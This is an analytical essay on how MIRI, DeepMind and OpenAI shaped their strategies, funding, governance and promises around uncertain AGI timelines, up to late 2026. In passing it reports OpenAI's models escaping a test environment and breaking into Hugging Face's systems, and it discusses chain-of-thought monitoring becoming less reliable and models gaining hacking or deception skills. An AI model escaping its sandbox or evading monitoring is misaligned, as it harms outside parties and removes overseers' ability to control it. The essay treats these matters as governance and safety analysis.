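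*MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (2013) gave practical reasons for the turn. Oxford and Cambridge had begun to publicise AI risk, and MIRI could not match their prestige. Good strategy research was hard to buy because few people could do it, whereas mathematicians could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on one draft within hours of MIRI posting it. A small workshop cost only about $5,000, which suited an institute short of money.

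None of these reasons is a new forecast. In a *Conversation about MIRI strategy* that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, later put online, a speaker who appears to be MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser said that MIRI had to start on the technical work "since no one else will". But the speaker gave more weight to other reasons, such as expecting that some insights into strategy would come only from doing the technical research. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that the institute had wanted to make this change for roughly a decade.

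### The bet that failed

In 2017 MIRI began a more engineering-heavy programme and kept most of it secret. Its researchers hoped to find a new way to build AI that would make it easier to align than systems trained by gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that the rest of the field used to train neural networks.

By December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, had concluded that the project had "largely failed". He explained in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main work. He could not tell whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

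The expected date of AGI did matter here. Soares wrote that the work was going too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment looked, and he could not have judged that without some date in mind. A research programme that needs thirty years will fail if AGI is twenty years away but may succeed if it is forty. Soares did not announce that AGI had come closer, so he more likely now expected the research to take longer.

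### Asking governments to stop

MIRI changed course again in 2023 and explained the change in January 2024. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) summarises the aim as "Shut it Down". MIRI continued its research at a lower priority.

This time, the expected date of AGI, the difficulty of alignment and other organisations' products all played a part. Some of MIRI's staff found OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected, and thought AGI might need few further advances. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one person who said 52. But MIRI had already thought AGI might be close, and had been pessimistic about alignment for years.

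The main change was that people were now listening. A *TIME* article in which Yudkowsky called for a halt was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely AI was to lead to doomsday. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the institute placing less of its hope in solving alignment in time and more in an international agreement. MIRI still thought the political plan was very unlikely to work, but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

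Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought MIRI was best at research, and expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI laboratories than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. A reader objected that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem would take too long to solve. This seems the better criticism, because MIRI's case for a halt relies heavily on the claim that nobody will solve alignment in time.

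In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to general readers in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As of December 2026, governments have not agreed to a halt. Three of the nine years in MIRI's median estimate have passed. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, far less time remains than MIRI's staff expected.

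### What donors allowed

In 2020, MIRI announced that its main project had failed, said that it did not know what to do next, and postponed its usual winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans. It could do this because it had already received about $6.4 million that year, against spending of slightly more than $7.4 million. Few companies could have done the same, since a company would have had to explain itself to shareholders and would probably have had customers waiting for the product.

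Donations also let the institute continue after its 2010 deadline for building AI passed. Investors would have wanted their money back, but MIRI's donors were funding an attempt to reduce a danger, and a later date for AGI left more time for that attempt.

But the freedom depended on a few people. Open Philanthropy supplied $4.38 million of the 2020 money, more than two-thirds. Its support was never guaranteed, since Holden Karnofsky, who later helped to run Open Philanthropy, had published a long criticism of the institute in 2012. The money may also run out, as MIRI's *2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) put its reserves at about two years' spending.

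The institute obtained charitable status in 2001 so that donations would be tax-deductible. US law limits how much such charities may lobby, and MIRI acknowledges that this restricts its work on policy, which is now its first priority.

### Influence on the people who build AI

Donations gave MIRI no say over any company's research. It could only try to persuade, and it often failed with people who knew its arguments well. Goertzel, who had directed the institute's research, rejected the view that anyone who succeeded in building advanced AGI would probably end the human race. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he said he had found no clear logical argument for it. Dario Amodei discussed strategy with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in October 2013, according to MIRI's report of the meeting (2014). He later co-founded Anthropic.

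Critics make a more serious charge, that the institute's warnings helped start the race to build AGI. The institute certainly helped AI founders meet investors. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) describes a "networking center for scientists, entrepreneurs, and investors", with a Summit that drew about 1,000 people. Peter Thiel, an important donor, became an early investor in DeepMind after meeting its founders through the Summit. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funded and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman seems to have meant this as a compliment, and suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it.

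Yudkowsky blames the people building AGI. In 2021 he wrote, also on Twitter, that OpenAI's launch had wrecked an early spirit of cooperation and badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. That is a fair complaint about how OpenAI's founders behaved, but it does not address Altman's point that Yudkowsky's own arguments helped persuade them to start.

The charge that the institute hastened AGI development is stronger on money and introductions than on ideas, since Legg had been predicting AGI since about 2000 and might well have tried to build it anyway. Nobody can say how much later DeepMind or OpenAI would have started without the institute. But by telling people that AGI could decide the future of humanity, the institute also told them that it was worth owning, and it had no power over what they did next.

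## DeepMind: a long research plan inside a commercial parent

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former computer game designer, summed up the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. He has often said that the founders saw it as a twenty-year project, which put AGI at about 2030. They had no product to sell in the meantime, and few venture funds can wait that long.

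### The first investors and the sale

Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, invested anyway. According to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026), it paid $1.85 million for 25% of DeepMind, which valued the company at $7.4 million. Other early backers included Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was worried about the dangers of AI.

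DeepMind began with games and built a system that learned to play seven Atari titles without instructions. In an interview at Stanford GSB (2026), Hassabis called games "the perfect proving ground" for new algorithms. A company with no customers can also use game scores to show investors progress.

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for £400 million, or about $650 million. That was nearly 90 times the earlier valuation, although Founders Fund's return was presumably smaller because later investors had diluted its stake. The investors had backed a twenty-year plan but got their money out in less than four years, leaving Google as the only owner waiting for AGI.

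Hassabis told *Wired* in 2015 that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, had asked him why he didn't use the company Page had already built. Building another Google would have taken most of Hassabis's career, and he preferred to spend it working on intelligence. Google also had far more computing power than a start-up could afford.

### The conditions attached to the sale

DeepMind's founders asked Google to keep their technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board. In a 2019 article for *1843*, *The Economist*'s sister magazine, Hal Hodson reported that the two companies had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of DeepMind's AGI whenever the laboratory built it. Because control depended on a capability rather than a date, the agreement suited founders who were unsure when AGI would arrive. But neither company published the text,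 so outsiders cannot tell what would have counted as AGI or who would have decided.

The ethics board did little that outsiders could see, and Google declined to name its members. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, the board first met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Musk came away thinking it was worthless. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google.

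The founders also gave up their legal power at once. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) list Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn as resigning from the board on 24 January 2014, the day three new directors joined. One of the new directors, Kenneth Yi, was still on the board ten years later. The founders continued to run the laboratory day to day, but they had sold their shares and had no vote on its board. If Google broke a promise, they could complain, resign or try to sue their employer.

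### The attempt to become independent

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a structure that would give them more protection. Their proposals included a partial spin-out from Google, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). They also suggested a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Parmy Olson, who broke the story in the *Wall Street Journal*, later described one version in *Supremacy* (2024) as a "global interest company" with duties beyond those it owed to Google.

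The usual British form for a nonprofit is a company limited by guarantee. It has members instead of shareholders, so nobody can sell control or collect the profits, and each member promises a small sum if the company fails. DeepMind's founders argued for something similar on the grounds that no single corporation should control such powerful AI, according to the *Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

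Google had good commercial reasons to refuse. DeepMind lost £302 million in 2017 and £470 million in 2018, according to City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*, and £477 million in 2019 (DeepMind, 2020). These losses total about £1.25 billion, roughly three times the purchase price. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also wrote off about $1.5 billion that DeepMind owed it, according to AIwire's *DeepMind, Google’s AI Unit, Reports Big Loss* (2020). If DeepMind had no shareholders, Google might have kept paying for the research without owning its most valuable result.

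Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. The founders had wanted people outside Google to have a say over AGI, but Hassabis told staff on a video call that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

The founders had little to bargain with because Google already owned the research and the computers. They could only threaten to leave and take colleagues with them. Suleyman did leave in 2022 and now runs Microsoft's AI division.

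### What the accounts show

DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, the year before the talks ended. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reports that turnover more than tripled that year. The later figures in the table come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024.

| Year | Turnover (£ million) | Result (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 103 | Loss of 470 |
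| 2019 | 265.5 | Loss of 477 |
| 2020 | 826.2 | First profit |
| 2023 | 1,527 | Profit of 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | Profit of 174 |

It is hard to tell from the profits whether DeepMind could support itself. All its turnover in 2024 came from other Alphabet companies paying for its research, and Alphabet can set the price. ITPro mentions a suspicion of "creative accounting" over the jump in 2020. The accounts also cover only the British company, so they do not show the full cost of Google's AI research.

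In the 2024 accounts, DeepMind's directors cite a written promise from Google to support the company for at least twelve months. Auditors routinely want such a letter from a parent company, and Google has funded DeepMind for more than a decade. But the directors mention no longer-term commitment, so a research plan that began with a twenty-year horizon formally depends on this promise.

### The merger with Google Brain

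Until 2023 DeepMind operated largely independently, according to Sifted, and could do research with no obvious commercial use. OpenAI's ChatGPT caught Google off guard, and in April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis. The new unit's main job was to develop Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products.

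The merger changed the researchers' work a good deal. Google later moved the team that runs the Gemini app into the laboratory, and in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months so that rivals could not use them. The DeepMind company reported in its accounts that the merger had "no impact" on its operations, which may be true of a legal entity whose workforce is on other Alphabet companies' payrolls.

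In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Google abolished his old post. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations, is a senior vice-president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake-up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said that senior executives in Google's cloud business welcomed the change.

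Google was under commercial pressure at the time. Its next flagship model was months late, and it had lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). News came later that month that Google would move about 90 staff who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs department, which also handles lobbying. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

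Hassabis gave a different reason for stepping back. He wrote in a memo, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what happened next. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed.

### A ladder instead of a finish line

Seven months after the merger, Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and six colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI* (2023). *Levels of AGI* proposes rating AI systems on two dimensions, performance and generality, instead of treating AGI as a single threshold. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is whether it can do a wide range of tasks or only a narrow set. The framework covers mental tasks, including learning new skills, and does not require a robot body.

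| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

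To reach a level as a general system, an AI must perform at that level on most mental tasks. A chatbot that writes like an expert but makes elementary mistakes on many other tasks therefore stays at level 1. Morris and colleagues thought level 2 came closest to what many people had meant by AGI. They ranked autonomy separately, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, because people may choose to give a capable system little freedom.

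The levels make it easier to compare forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is close to level 3 because of its top-tenth standard. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* plans for level 4, now called "Exceptional", and describes it as plausible by 2030. Legg said in January 2026 that there was a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning AI that can handle the ordinary mental tasks people do. That sounds like level 2, so his date does not conflict with the paper's.

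The framework still has no agreed test. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to include or how many count as "most", and said that a benchmark would have to keep changing. In March 2026 Google DeepMind tried to fill part of this gap with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which lists ten mental abilities, including memory, attention and social understanding, and proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults on each. The resulting profile of strengths and weaknesses would be useful to a researcher, but a contract that gives someone control of AGI would still have to specify which level counts and who judges whether a system has reached it.

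### What Google's patience bought

AlphaFold is the best evidence that a wealthy parent company can protect long-term research. In 2016, DeepMind began working on predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, which biologists had attempted for about fifty years. In a blind contest in 2020, the second version of AlphaFold scored a median of 92.4 out of 100, an accuracy comparable to that of many laboratory experiments. DeepMind later put more than 200 million predicted structures online for free. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work with him, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with the biochemist David Baker.

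DeepMind did the main work on AlphaFold while losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and few venture investors would have accepted such losses for results that the company gave away. But Google may not have been the only organisation that could have paid for it. Baker's university group came close to AlphaFold's accuracy in 2021 after seeing DeepMind present its approach, so academic scientists might have got there on their own some years later.

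AlphaFold also doesn't settle the argument about AGI, because *Levels of AGI* classifies it as superhuman but narrow. Google had shown that it would pay for long-term science while AGI seemed far away and DeepMind's work had little bearing on Google's main business. When ChatGPT made general AI valuable, Google took closer control of the laboratory. A parent company probably finds it easiest to be patient when AGI is distant and most wants control when AGI looks near, which is when DeepMind's founders had most wanted independence.

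An independent DeepMind might also have moved its researchers onto products. Training large models is so expensive that the company would have needed a great deal of money from an investor, who would have wanted something in return. So the merger is weaker evidence that the 2014 sale was a mistake than Google's treatment of the sale's conditions is.

The ban on military use has weakened. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. Hassabis co-signed the post explaining the change, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 600 employees, many of them at DeepMind, had asked Pichai to refuse such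 work.

The Pentagon agreement says Google's models should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, according to *شورش در گوگل بر سر همکاری با پنتاگون*, a summary of Western reports by the Iranian news site Tabnak. But it gives Google no veto over the government's lawful decisions. The blog post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen. Whether Google has broken a contract depends on unpublished wording, but the Pentagon agreement is plainly hard to reconcile with what the founders asked for.

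Hassabis still defends the trade, at least on its scientific results. Asked at Stanford how the 2010 plan had turned out, he said that in its broad arcs it had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps". A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes Hassabis as wanting both to do pure science and to play a pivotal part when humans meet a new kind of intelligence. Google's money served the first ambition very well. For the second, Hassabis has a senior title and Pichai listens to him, but he cannot overrule Pichai.

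Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists and a co-founder of Google Brain, left in August 2026 with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean said that outside a public company they could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the computing power. The arrangement is close to the partial spin-out Alphabet denied DeepMind in 2021, except that Dean's company is new and Google keeps Gemini.

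## OpenAI's Charter: a mission written for an unknown date

DeepMind's founders tried to settle who would control AGI in an agreement that neither company published, but OpenAI put its own terms on its website in its Charter. Willison (2026), a programmer who has traced how the site describes AGI, dates the Charter to April 2018, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit laboratory with no products. The Charter is about 400 words long, and much of it deals with OpenAI's uncertainty about when AGI would come and who would build it.

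### No deadline, and a goal that others can reach

OpenAI acknowledges in its Charter that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain", and it sets no target year. It therefore cannot miss a deadline, as Yudkowsky did after aiming for 2010, but it also has no obvious moment to ask whether its plan has failed. MIRI's leaders gave up their main research project in 2020 because it was too slow for the time they thought they had. The Charter gives readers no such estimate for judging whether OpenAI's work is too slow.

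OpenAI's 2018 Charter refers to stages of development instead of dates. At the time, OpenAI published most of its research, but it expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew. It expected AI to change society well before AGI, and it worried about a race in the "late stage" of development. This wording lets OpenAI change its behaviour as AGI gets closer without predicting when AGI will arrive, but it also leaves OpenAI to decide which stage development has reached.

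The economic definition of AGI is a poor test of whether AGI has arrived, but it suited a laboratory that did not know which research would work, because it describes what a system can do and not how to build it. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that around 2017 OpenAI was scaling up several lines of research, including programs that learn by playing against themselves, robotics and a network that modelled language. The language work led to GPT. Because the mission did not depend on a method, OpenAI could put most of its money into language models without rewriting the mission. A definition based on paid work also allows a company to present rising sales as progress towards AGI, which helps persuade investors during a long wait.

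OpenAI also counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps somebody else to build safe and beneficial AGI. A company that existed only to build AGI first would fail if a rival got there before it, even if everyone else benefited. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". He is quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign by lawyers, AI policy groups and former employees to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose. The condition of helping others is easy to meet, since almost any published paper helps other researchers a little. The campaign's Not For Private Gain (2026) update criticises OpenAI for sometimes describing its mission as building AGI, which leaves out the part about others.

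But OpenAI also argues in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. It expects to need "substantial resources" as well. So although OpenAI is content for someone else to succeed, it must also raise a great deal of money and remain among the leading AI developers.

### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI tried to reconcile the two aims by promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. Its stated reason is the fear of a race that leaves no time for safety precautions.

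Suppose two laboratories are a month apart and each could spend three months testing its next model. Each has a strong reason not to, because the other might take the lead in the meantime. If the laboratory that is behind has promised to stop competing and help the leader, the leader can run the tests and use the other's researchers and computers. This works only if the leader believes the promise and no third laboratory is close behind.

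The promise is triggered by a forecast rather than a capability, a declaration or a calendar date. OpenAI suggests that the trigger would typically be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Using a forecast is sensible in principle, because if OpenAI waited for a rival to demonstrate AGI, the dangerous part of the race would already be over. But the Charter doesn't specify who makes the forecast.

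The wording also gives OpenAI discretion. The two-year figure is only an example of what a typical condition "might be", and OpenAI would settle the details case by case. Assistance could mean anything from lending a few safety researchers to handing over every data centre OpenAI rents, so OpenAI could comply in good faith and still do very little.

### Testing the promise in November 2026

Anthropic is a natural rival to test. In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as they had been. For the two-year window from November 2026 to November 2028, the AI Futures Project's forecasts differ greatly from those of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

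| Forecaster | Milestone | Chance by November 2028 | Does the promise apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI research that needs no humans | Above 50% | Yes, if this counts as AGI |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, so somewhat higher | Close to the line |
| LEAP experts | AGI, by the institute's definition | Well below 20% | No |

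The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. If OpenAI counted that as AGI, its Charter would already commit it to helping Anthropic. But the Charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and AI research is a tiny part of the economy. Automating all white-collar work comes much closer to that definition, and the project's estimates of its likelihood range from well below even odds to well above.

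LEAP's experts give a median date of 2050 for AGI. In effect, they put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%, so the chance by 2028 must be smaller. At those odds, OpenAI can keep competing. Part of the difference comes from the institute's stricter definition, which would exclude a system that Anthropic used only internally.

The promise might never take effect on LEAP's figures, which imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If 2050 came without AGI and nobody had learned anything new, the chance of AGI in the next 15 years would be one in three (20 of the remaining 60 percentage points), still far from even odds within two years. A forecaster whose estimates are spread this widely would reach the trigger only after striking new evidence narrowed them, and by then the leader may be much less than two years from AGI.

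Most forecasts also give the chance that anyone builds AGI, while the promise concerns one project. Suppose there is a 60% chance that some company succeeds by November 2028 and, if one does, a two-in-three chance that Anthropic is first. Anthropic's chance of being first by that date is then 40%, so OpenAI need not stop. To pass 50%, Anthropic's two-in-three chance would have to rise above five in six. The promise therefore suits a race with one clear leader. It helps much less when several laboratories are close together, which is when each has the most reason to cut corners.

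The evidence is also hard for a competitor to get. Anthropic cut much of METR's best evidence from the public report to avoid helping other developers, which include OpenAI. Unless the two companies had already begun to cooperate, OpenAI would have to decide whether to abandon its business based on a rival's edited test results.

The promise binds OpenAI only if it believes that AGI is near and that a rival is ahead. According to Not For Private Gain, Sam Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If OpenAI believes this, it has no reason to think a rival will get there first. It would also have no reason to think a rival was close if it believed AGI was decades away. Announcing that AGI is near and a rival is ahead would be awkward for OpenAI before it sells shares to the public.

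### Who counts as value-aligned

Even if everyone accepted the odds, OpenAI could say that Anthropic isn't a "value-aligned" project, because the Charter doesn't define the term. People disagree even about whether OpenAI lives up to its own principles. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations contained serious misconceptions about the company's commitment to those principles.

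OpenAI and Anthropic have also disagreed openly about what caution requires. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some work on its models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. OpenAI could cite the contrast as evidence that Anthropic is not safety-conscious. Anthropic could reply that OpenAI paused because it had more to fix. In July OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

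Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A company can be safety-conscious without having solved alignment, so some rivals might still qualify for OpenAI's help. But if OpenAI required the leading project to show that its AI was safe before helping it, no project would qualify.

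Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic should judge whether Anthropic qualifies. If it did, OpenAI would lose its business and Anthropic would gain its strongest competitor's help. An outside panel could at least rule without a stake in the answer, but OpenAI has never said it would accept one.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

The Charter gained some official standing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had to be satisfied that the change did not harm the charity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions for not objecting, one of which was that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this one of the key concessions, according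 to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

California's terms are weaker than they first appear. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agrees that the company "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles" it will use. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, including a change of control or a new mission for the company, but these do not include edits to the Charter. A lawyer could argue that the agreement fixes the Charter's text as it stood in October 2025, but this is not stated explicitly.

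Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI left the promise out of the new company's certificate of incorporation, and concludes that the promise does not legally bind the company. An attorney general might still object if OpenAI openly abandoned a principle it had agreed to follow. They would find it much harder to win a case over a promise that OpenAI said it still stood by but had not yet had reason to act on.

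Whether OpenAI stops competing and assists a rival could depend heavily on whether its directors treat the rival's lead as a safety and security issue. On such issues they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. If they instead treated the lead as a matter of business strategy, they could consider the cost to investors of stopping. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", and assisting a competitor could plausibly be classified either way.

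On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, in a lawsuit prompted by the Hugging Face attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts are used to such questions and can examine whether a company supervised a test properly, but they have little basis for deciding whether a rival laboratory shares humanity's values and has a 51% chance of building AGI by a certain month.

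### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a second statement of what guides it. It sets out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It keeps the mission from 2018 but changes most of the rest.

| | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | The same |
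| Mentions of "AGI" | 12 | 2 |
| Definition of AGI | Based on economically valuable work | None |
| If a rival comes close first | Stop competing and assist it | Not mentioned |
| Cooperation on safety | Work with research and policy institutions | Periods of work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" |

Altman expects OpenAI to need such periods of cooperation until it has solved serious safety or social problems, "before proceeding further with our work". He gives no odds or time limit, and OpenAI stays in the race throughout. His expectation covers a case that the 2018 promise leaves out. The Charter has no rule for stopping when OpenAI is in the lead, but a problem that needs solving before work continues could arise whoever is ahead.

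Altman does not mention the Charter or say whether the new principles replace it. OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the guide to its work in its June policy agenda, which also does not mention the Charter. Yet the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September, with the promise intact, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain. The campaign says OpenAI has given little indication of how it now regards the promise. It asked the company to say in its first annual report on the mission whether it is still committed to the promise and what it has done to prepare.

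Critics see OpenAI's new treatment of competition as a retreat. An article on the Vietnamese site index.vn calls it a "180-degree shift" and claims that OpenAI will now put being competitive ahead of AI for everyone. That last claim goes too far, because Altman's example is about trading off some freedom for users against society's resilience, and he says nothing there about beating rivals. But OpenAI's position on stepping aside did change. It made the promise when it had no customers and few investors, and left it out of its new principles once keeping it would have been very expensive.

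Lévesque (2026), a law professor, makes a broader version of this criticism in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, which compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three end up following the market whatever their legal structure, and settle conflicts in favour of financial interests. Fortune (2026) reports that the word "safely" has disappeared from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the mission sentence in the Charter never contained the word.

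There is a reasonable case that OpenAI simply updated an old plan. The promise assumed that one project would pull ahead and that AGI would be a single event. By 2026 several companies were close together, and if OpenAI had withdrawn, the others would have kept competing. AGI also looks less like a single event than it once did. Pachocki argues that an AI can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. If so, a rule tied to AGI may apply too late, and fewer mentions of AGI could mean that OpenAI is thinking more carefully about what comes before it.

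Helping the leader could also cause harm, because fewer people would control the most powerful AI if the two strongest laboratories joined forces. OpenAI warns against undue concentration of power in both documents. The German technology publisher heise mentions two interpretations in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026): that OpenAI is maturing and now addresses present problems, and that its language about spreading power could be a response to political pressure and the threat of regulation.

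The case for an update explains why OpenAI might want a different promise, but not why it left out the old one without comment. Under the heading of adaptability, Altman pledges to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, yet the same document doesn't mention the company's best-known commitment. If OpenAI thinks the promise no longer fits a crowded field, it could say so and defend a replacement. Leaving the old text online lets it keep the credit for a promise it may have no plan to carry out.

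### From stepping aside to shared limits

OpenAI has since argued for limits that would bind every laboratory. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested, three years before the 2026 principles, that the leading developers might agree to cap how fast AI capability grows each year, backed by an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. The 2026 proposals came after the Hugging Face attack, when the company was under much more pressure.

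On 6 September Pachocki called for "extreme caution". He expected that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce. He also wrote that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary. Yet he said the company was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement as the only way to stay at the frontier. This repeats the Charter's argument for technical leadership and has the same weakness, because a laboratory that must stay at the frontier will find it hard to slow down while others do not.

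Later that month Altman backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace the frontier". He also told the United Nations Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The article adds that OpenAI and Anthropic still went on releasing advanced models.

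Altman and Brockman made the most detailed proposal on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under this proposal, laboratories would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

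OpenAI favours perplexity as a measure of capability. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and a better model has a lower score. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word that comes next. If that probability is always one in eight, the perplexity is 8, the same as if the model were choosing at random among eight equally likely words. In general, for a passage of *n* words to which the model assigned probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

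Perplexity is a number, which appeals to an organisation that cannot date or define AGI. Nobody has to decide whether a system outperforms humans at "most" work, or forecast what a rival will do in two years. But the score depends on the text, so laboratories would need a common test that none of them had trained on. Later training could also make a model better at hacking or deception in ways the score does not capture. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI wants other evaluations alongside perplexity and says the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on whether people can still monitor what models do.

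Monitoring is a sensible place to start. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out before they act, but Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. One cause is that models with better basic training can do more without writing out their reasoning, so a falling perplexity score may mean that monitoring is about to get harder.

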